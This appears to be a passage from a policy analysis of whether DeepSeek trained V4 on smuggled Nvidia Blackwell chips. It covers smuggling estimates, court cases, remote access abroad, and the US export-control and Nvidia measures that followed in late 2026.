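V4's post-training probably took a larger share of the computing than V3's did. DeepSeek had to train more than ten specialist models, and chips reach much lower utilization in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The technical report describes a scheduling system that can interrupt any job on the cluster to run a more urgent one, which suggests that several projects needed the same chips.

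DeepSeek's H800s could therefore have been enough for V4's final runs but not for everything else the company wanted to do. A few thousand Blackwells would have eased that shortage whether DeepSeek used them for pretraining or experiments, so the totals can't show which chips it used for each.

### The press figure of 2,000 to 2,300 chips

PhoneArena's figure of 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Blackwells is very close to the study's best estimate for V4-Pro. The match is weaker evidence for either figure than two independent measurements would be, because the study only calculated how many chips DeepSeek would have needed if Blackwells did all the pretraining in two to three months. If it had assumed a four-month run, its best estimate would have been well below PhoneArena's figure.

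Almost any plausible number would also have fit the study's wide range. Someone inventing a figure might well have chosen about 2,000, because DeepSeek had already said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips.

The chips PhoneArena named, the B100 and B200, also fit V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. For V4-Flash, 2,000 to 2,300 chips would exceed the study's best estimate but fall within its range of 250 to 4,500.

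## Evidence on how Blackwell chips reached Chinese companies, and where they were

Many Blackwell chips have reached China despite the export rules, and Chinese companies use many more in other countries. The evidence comes from court cases, trade statistics and loan documents, and very little of it concerns DeepSeek. Public records show that DeepSeek was planning a data center in Inner Mongolia, but not that it had one running when the official made the allegation.

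### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers use abroad.

Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach its estimate. One starts from the diversions that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000.

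The model must treat roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases as real, since that is a quarter of 530,000. The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, but only about 160,000 at 80 percent, and Epoch AI considers both rates possible. It based its middle value for the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

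The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000.

The two results are close, but they rest partly on the same evidence. Some cases appear in both calculations, and servers that reporters found on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors traced from the seller. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents isn't fully independent either. It extends earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from that same work.

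Nearly 90 percent of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them in a late 2025 audit, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia and Megaspeed are right, the total from Epoch AI's list of cases would fall by about 40 percent. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

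Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, about half of them Blackwells. The 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells that Unemployment Labs estimated for V4-Pro would be less than 2 percent of the Blackwells smuggled that year. DeepSeek could therefore have bought enough without being an unusually large customer, but so could many other Chinese companies.

### Trade statistics

Customs records provide another way to look for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China does not prohibit the sale of these chips. In October 2026, for example, Malaysia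 intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers falsely labeled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

Part of the gap may come from lawful trade, because China records where imported goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a trader in Singapore, who sells it on to China, only China's figures will show trade between Malaysia and China.

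SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure for smuggling as a whole. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The number comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted SemiAnalysis' figure of 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. A GB200 rack draws about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so if all the chips were in such racks, there would be about 900,000. That is still nearly twice Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips of all types, though SemiAnalysis' figure may include most of 2026.

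Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) set out some public evidence for the claim. China reports importing 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This shows that many servers travel through other countries, but the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices, and found that shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for an ordinary server.

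They estimate that the suspicious trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If these were eight-chip B300 servers drawing 14 kilowatts each, they would need 385 megawatts, about a quarter of SemiAnalysis' 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years, other routes or private sources. Prices also rose most sharply in 2026, but DeepSeek had probably begun training V4-Pro by January, so the strongest part of this evidence comes too late to apply to V4.

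### The prosecutions

Court cases give more detail about individual chips and buyers. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts four US federal cases since 2025 that involve a similar use of shell companies and false paperwork. The table includes the two largest US cases and one from Singapore, with Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips.

| Case | Chips | Value | Status |
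|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (United States) | H100s and H200s; 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | $160 million | Guilty plea |
| Supermicro (United States) | about 80,000, half of them B200s | $2.5 billion | Co-founder charged in March 2026 |
| Aperia (Singapore) | about 10,000 H100s | $250 million | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |

The Hao Global case shows that the dollar value of a scheme can overstate how many chips reached China. At $25,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Aperia, $160 million would buy about 6,400 H100s. The plea deal indicates that less than a third of that number reached China. The case also shows that smugglers could get large shipments through, but it involved Hopper chips, so it doesn't help explain the Blackwell traces.

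The Supermicro case is more relevant. Prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived in China in April and May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, that would be about 16,000 chips. The shipments included B200s from April 2025, early enough for DeepSeek to have used some for V4-Flash.

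Grunewald identifies the company as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the allegation that OBON wasn't using the servers itself.

Singapore charged three men in a $390 million fraud case over suspected sales of Nvidia chips to China via Malaysia, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Aperia case appears to be part of that case. In November 2026, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300.

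The sources don't identify DeepSeek as a buyer in any of these cases. This is only weak evidence that it didn't buy smuggled chips, because prosecutors mainly pursue sellers and middlemen they can arrest, and those people may not know who ended up using the servers.

The Information's smuggling report alleges that DeepSeek's suppliers set up a data center for inspection before moving the servers. One of the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list supports this detail. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. Buyers of that many chips would have had a reason to prepare a site for inspection.

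### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them from a data center in another country to train its models. This was generally legal while DeepSeek was developing V4 if the owner was not Chinese. Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies.

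ByteDance, for example, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Unemployment Labs. That is at least 14 times as many as V4-Pro is thought to have needed, so a company could train a model of V4's size by using a small part of such a site for a few months.

Moving the data is not a serious obstacle. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Fortune. At four bytes each, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would fill about 130 terabytes, or six large hard drives, and the finished weights would fit on one.

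Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. Stanciuc says Alibaba, for example, could have done this. Officials suspected that companies had made such purchases under the confusing rules of 2025, but their suspicion is not evidence that DeepSeek made any.

These routes can be hard to tell apart, as the case of Moonshot, the lab that makes the Kimi models, shows. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios made a statement about Moonshot's access to chips in Thailand, which China Money Network also mentions. His statement suggests remote access, though someone could have acquired the chips there illegally. In November, Bloomberg reported on Chinese financing documents. According to Grunewald, they show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China that belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the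 documents.

Both accounts could be true. Moonshot seems to depend on chips abroad. According to The Business Times, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips.

There is less evidence that DeepSeek used this route. The State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 said DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips in Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it had succeeded. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese labs use Blackwells and that Nvidia knows this. They discuss remote access at length but do not say where DeepSeek's chips were.

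### DeepSeek in Inner Mongolia

The official told Reuters that the Blackwells were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia. The region is a plausible location because it has abundant power and a cool climate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site there with 221 megawatts of computing equipment, possibly used by ByteDance. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes another, owned by Huawei, with 170 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks both use Ascend chips.

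The first public sign of a DeepSeek site came in April 2026, nearly two months after the allegation, when the company advertised jobs in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) inferred from the advertisements that DeepSeek would build a data center. In *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, the technology writer Kevin Xu (2026) wrote that DeepSeek was "growing" its presence in the region, which could mean it was already there. Xu had previously assumed that its data centers were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing.

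In July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was planning a one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab. Oladimeji (2026), in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*, reports that part of it is due to open by the end of 2027 or in early 2028. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* adds that DeepSeek has not announced the project and that its chip suppliers are unknown. Data Center Map's directory entry, *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, also lists the site as planned and gives no exact location.

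DeepSeek can't have trained V4 in a data center that won't open until the end of 2027. Older reports linking the company to the region don't show that it trained V4 elsewhere in the region. China Daily's *Hohhot's three intelligent computing centers deploy DeepSeek* (February 2025) reported that three computing centers near the region's capital were running DeepSeek's models. But other companies operated those centers, and anyone can run DeepSeek's published models.

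DeepSeek could still have had chips in Inner Mongolia by February 2026. It might have rented space in someone else's building, and the official might have called that space DeepSeek's data center. The GB200 racks needed for V4-Pro would draw roughly 4 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the power at the VNET site. Satellite images would be unlikely to reveal such a small cluster inside a large building, and they wouldn't show who owned it.

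The official named the region before the job advertisements appeared, which suggests some knowledge of DeepSeek's plans. But Inner Mongolia is popular enough with data center companies that the official could have guessed it. The official might also have known about the planned site and wrongly concluded that the chips were already there. The later reports make DeepSeek's interest in the region more credible, but they don't confirm that the Blackwells were there.

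### Racks and eight-chip servers

Smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which fit the trace in V4-Flash but not the one in V4-Pro. The V4-Pro trace matches chips that manufacturers usually sell in 72-chip racks. The Financial Times, as quoted by Epoch AI, described the B200, a chip used in eight-chip servers, as the most sought-after and widely available chip on the Chinese black market in mid-2025.

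In November 2026 Bloomberg found a GB300 rack, a Blackwell system, in Shanghai. A Chinese company had offered it as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the documents included its serial number. A GB300 rack is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle, according to The Business Times.

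Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* reports that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed sending the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 as a demonstration unit. Gigabyte said it had the necessary export license and didn't know how the rack had reached China. A second company had described a GB200 server at the same data center when it took out a loan in late 2025. That was early enough for training V4-Pro, but neither company has a known connection to the model.

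These discoveries show that smugglers can move racks, or at least their parts. A rack's 18 trays of processors can travel separately, which would fit The Information's account of servers being taken apart and brought into China in pieces. The buyer would still have to rebuild the racks and install liquid cooling.

A bigger difficulty is that the Shanghai documents identify only one rack and one server, while the best estimate for V4-Pro corresponds to 28 to 35 racks. The Shanghai data center may hold more equipment. Companies linked to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, used up to $270 million worth of AI equipment as collateral, much of it registered at that data center, according to a Reuters investigation that Radar Digital cites. If the collateral were all Blackwell equipment, it would amount to about 3,900 chips at $70,000 each, but it may include other hardware.

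DeepSeek may instead have trained V4-Pro on racks outside China. Data centers in Southeast Asia could buy many racks openly, and no one would have had to take them apart. The 32 racks that INF Tech reportedly used through an Indonesian telecom company held about 2,300 chips, almost exactly the number estimated for V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have made a similar arrangement while using smuggled eight-chip servers for V4-Flash. That would explain why the two models have different traces, though nobody has published evidence of such a deal.

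DeepSeek would have needed far fewer racks if it used GB200s only to create V4-Pro's starting values, but it would have had little reason to do that. Purchase records or serial numbers linked to DeepSeek could show which explanation is right, as Gigabyte's records did for the rack in Shanghai.

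## How Washington and Nvidia acted after the allegation

The US government took its broadest measures against Chinese use of Blackwell chips in November 2026, nine months after the allegation, during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to chips abroad and put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Nvidia tightened its own checks, but none of these steps singled out DeepSeek.

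| Date (2026) | Action | Connection to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | John Moolenaar's letter on Nvidia's technical help | Direct, but about older chips and before the allegation |
| March | Charges against Supermicro's co-founder | DeepSeek not identified as a buyer |
| June | Administration holds off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | Direct |
| June (press report) | BIS guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Covers all companies headquartered in China |
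| November 19 | BIS rule on remote access takes effect | Covers all companies headquartered in China |
| November 23 | BIS files the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies | DeepSeek not among the seven |
| November 30 | Nvidia announces mandatory location checks | Covers all cloud companies outside the United States |

### DeepSeek's own position

In June, the interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration put the listing on hold. The panel's approval doesn't confirm the Blackwell allegation, because officials had also accused DeepSeek of helping China's military, and the panel may have acted on that.

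BIS needs much less evidence to put a company on the Entity List than prosecutors need to convict one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the November listing rests on a "significant risk" of diversion and includes no claim that any took place. The government could therefore list DeepSeek without proving that the company had Blackwells or revealing the source of its information.

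A listing on the same terms would require a license to send DeepSeek anything covered by US export rules, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. This would not affect Blackwells, which BIS already refuses to license for China. But DeepSeek would probably lose its chance to buy H200s, for which BIS now considers applications case by case. The listing would not stop DeepSeek from running chips it already has. Americans could still download its models, because the Entity List restricts what others send to a company, not what the company publishes.

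### The guidance on foreign subsidiaries

BIS's guidance on foreign subsidiaries responded to concerns about chip manufacturing as well as Blackwell servers. According to Stanciuc, officials feared that Chinese companies had also used the gap in the rules to have AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others.

Stanciuc does not link the guidance to DeepSeek. The guidance told sellers how BIS interpreted the existing rules. It came after V4's release, so it could affect only later purchases, not chips that subsidiaries had already bought.

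### The November rule on remote access

BIS announced the rule on November 15, three days after Unemployment Labs published its study of the weights. The study is unlikely to have prompted the rule, which amends ten parts of the export regulations and must have taken more than three days to write. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed and written the rule. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) took this as a sign that officials outside the Commerce Department had pushed for the rule.

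BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips in the data center instead. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a license if they know the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a license. BIS will review applications case by case.

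"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A data center reaches that limit with 750 H200s, about 333 B200s or 300 GB200s (just over four racks). The 2,000 to 2,500 GB200s that Unemployment Labs estimated for V4-Pro have a combined TPP of 80 million to 100 million, about seven or eight times the limit. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on rented chips abroad, which was probably legal at the time, the data center would now need a license to provide them.

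A smaller model could still be trained within the limit. Running at 35 percent of their 16-bit speed, 333 B200s could pretrain V4-Flash in less than four months, while 300 GB200s would need about 14 months to pretrain V4-Pro. A lab would gain little by splitting a large training run among several sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share work over a network. But it could run separate experiments at unconnected sites.

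The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the sales. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. This part of the rule is more relevant to The Information's account of smuggling through data centers in Southeast Asia, because BIS can now examine the buyer before the servers leave. A convincing front company might still obtain a license.

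Several gaps remain:

- The restriction on remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shopping sites and social networks. The same chips can train language models, so BIS would have to find out what a customer is actually doing with them.
- Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.
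- Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule threatens those that carry on without one with "future export restrictions", which may not worry an operator that needs no more American chips.

BIS is taking comments until January 19, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important issues, so the details could change.

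The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Suppliers seem to have reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If these reports are right, the rule is already reducing the supply of rented chips, but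 may also be hurting companies in the region that have no Chinese customers.

### Megaspeed and the missing footnote

BIS filed the listing of Megaspeed on November 23, about two years into the government's investigation of the company. In late 2024, a Commerce Department official reportedly visited one of Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and saw American AI chips packed in boxes, as if for shipment elsewhere (Wright, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Megaspeed Blacklisting Comes With a Glaring Loophole*).

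Bot Mutiny summarizes a November 17 joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments described what happened next. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected a site with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS waited another 17 months before listing the company.

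Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, telling CNBC that other departments had pushed for a listing and that "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The administration had given much the same reason for not listing DeepSeek.

The sequence also makes Nvidia's December 2025 statement look worse. Nvidia called the alleged DeepSeek scheme "far-fetched" six months after it had stopped selling to a large Southeast Asian customer that the government suspected of smuggling. The statement was about one method, so it may have been accurate, but Nvidia already knew that diversion in Southeast Asia was a serious concern.

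Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The listing also covers Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself. Malaysia's investment agency will advise every data center operator in the country not to host or serve the seven companies, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The only reported link to DeepSeek is the recent investment by companies tied to Alice Huang, which came too late to provide chips for V4.

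Critics soon argued that the listing might not work. In *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Revell (2026) describes it as barring Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors, but Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Through its "foreign direct product" rules, the United States claims authority over many products made abroad with American technology. BIS often applies one of these rules to a company by adding a footnote to its Entity List entry, but Megaspeed's entry has no such footnote.

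Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who had also commented on the DeepSeek allegation, wrote that the omission "prevented the rule from having any impact". He thought it was either a drafting error or a deliberate move to weaken the rule. Wright likewise concluded that Megaspeed could still buy chips through suppliers in Taiwan. BIS rejected this, and a Commerce official told reporters that existing rules covered AI chips shipped anywhere in the world.

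BIS seems to have the stronger argument on AI chips. A separate foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips sent to any country, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in its November 19 rule. The chips are therefore subject to US export rules even if they come from Taiwan, and the listing requires a license for everything subject to those rules. Sellers would also need a license under the new requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where Megaspeed operates. The missing footnote could still matter for less advanced equipment made abroad.

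### Nvidia's location checks

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, hours before the Megaspeed listing, after Trump assured it that his return would not endanger national security. Huang had long argued for selling more chips to China, but when he returned, Nvidia was under pressure to show that it could control where its chips went.

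On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data center chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies each chip's identity and location. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the software was previously optional and that the results will be available for BIS audits. Nvidia is also appointing a chief compliance officer and creating a national security team.

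Regular location checks could make the scheme in The Information's report much riskier. An inspection shows only that the servers were there that day, but regular checks could soon reveal that hundreds of chips had moved or stopped reporting. The chips might already be in China by then, and if a smuggler had disconnected them from the network, Nvidia would know they were missing but not where they had gone. Investigators would still learn which company had bought them without having to work it out from shipping records.

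TechPowerUp describes the requirement as applying to companies that rent out chips, so someone who buys servers for their own use could fall outside it. It also can't recover the Blackwells that smugglers have already brought into China. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, so operators would still have to check their customers to comply with the remote-access rule.

### Congress

Moolenaar sent his letter, the clearest congressional action about DeepSeek and Nvidia, almost four weeks before the Blackwell allegation. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the House China committee had obtained documents from Nvidia about its technical help to DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Government, the documents credited R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". Nvidia had also proposed offering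 DeepSeek as a product for businesses to run on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's help concerned H800s, so it is not evidence about whether DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. Moolenaar wrote that China's military later used the models, but that does not establish whether Nvidia could have known this would happen when it helped. His letter shows that a chipmaker's engineers can help a Chinese lab get more out of the hardware it already has, which shipment limits alone do not prevent.

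After the Megaspeed revelations, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced Commerce to decide within 30 days whether to list the company, but BIS acted first. Other bills go further. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. The MATCH Act would cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment. On November 24, ChinaTechNews.com reported that all three had bipartisan support and were on course to join the annual defense bill, perhaps within weeks. OpenAI was among the AI developers backing them.

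On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still described the MATCH Act as forthcoming, along with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of chips. That power would give the November restrictions, which currently depend on rules about shipments, a firmer legal basis. Nanos and colleagues also discussed a congressional hearing for Huang and compared it with earlier hearings where legislators publicly shamed large technology companies.

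### What the case says about export controls

Supporters of the controls argue that nobody would pay smugglers for Blackwells or take servers apart if legal chips were good enough. They see the smuggling as evidence that the controls work where the government enforces them. Opponents reply that the controls have failed if a lab as closely watched as DeepSeek could get several thousand banned chips. They add that the policy encourages China to build a chip industry that no longer needs Nvidia.

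There is good evidence that a chip shortage constrains Chinese labs. DeepSeek blamed the shortage for the limits on V4-Pro's service, and Moonshot expects slower releases if it loses its chips abroad. Both companies have a motive to excuse delays and high prices, but such admissions also embarrass them.

It is harder to argue that the controls kept DeepSeek from training a strong model. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models. If DeepSeek used Blackwells, V4 isn't evidence of what Chinese labs can do with the chips they may legally have. But DeepSeek could have pretrained V4-Pro on its 2,048 H800s in about five months. Perfect enforcement of the Blackwell ban would probably have delayed the model and left DeepSeek fewer chips for experiments, but not prevented it.

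Opponents can also point to Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that works well. Supporters answer that the government hardly tried to stop the smuggling. The slow response to Megaspeed supports this claim, and the reported halt to shipments in November suggests that suppliers react quickly once they expect consequences.

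But the delays were partly political. The administration delayed action against both Megaspeed and DeepSeek to avoid upsetting Beijing, and it could do so again during the next trade negotiation. The argument that better enforcement would fix the controls therefore depends on the government continuing to enforce them even when it wants good relations with China.

DeepSeek's early work with Huawei on V4 and its reported attempt to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips give some support to the claim that export controls push China toward Huawei. However, Beijing has its own reasons to promote domestic chips, so DeepSeek might have done some of this even if it could have bought Blackwells freely.

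The two complaints about the controls also partly conflict. A lab that can easily get smuggled Blackwells has less need for Huawei's chips, so the more smuggling there is, the less the controls push Chinese companies toward domestic chips. Both complaints can still be partly true, because smuggled chips are expensive and the supply could stop at any time. But supporters of the controls face the same trade-off, since the November measures, if they work, will make Huawei's chips more attractive.

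How much this helps Huawei depends on whether it can make more chips. DeepSeek was already waiting for Huawei to ship its Ascend 950 systems in volume, which suggests that production limited Huawei's sales more than demand did. Extra customers would then do little for Huawei in the short term, though their money could pay for new factories. The MATCH Act targets the equipment that Chinese chipmakers would need to fill those factories.
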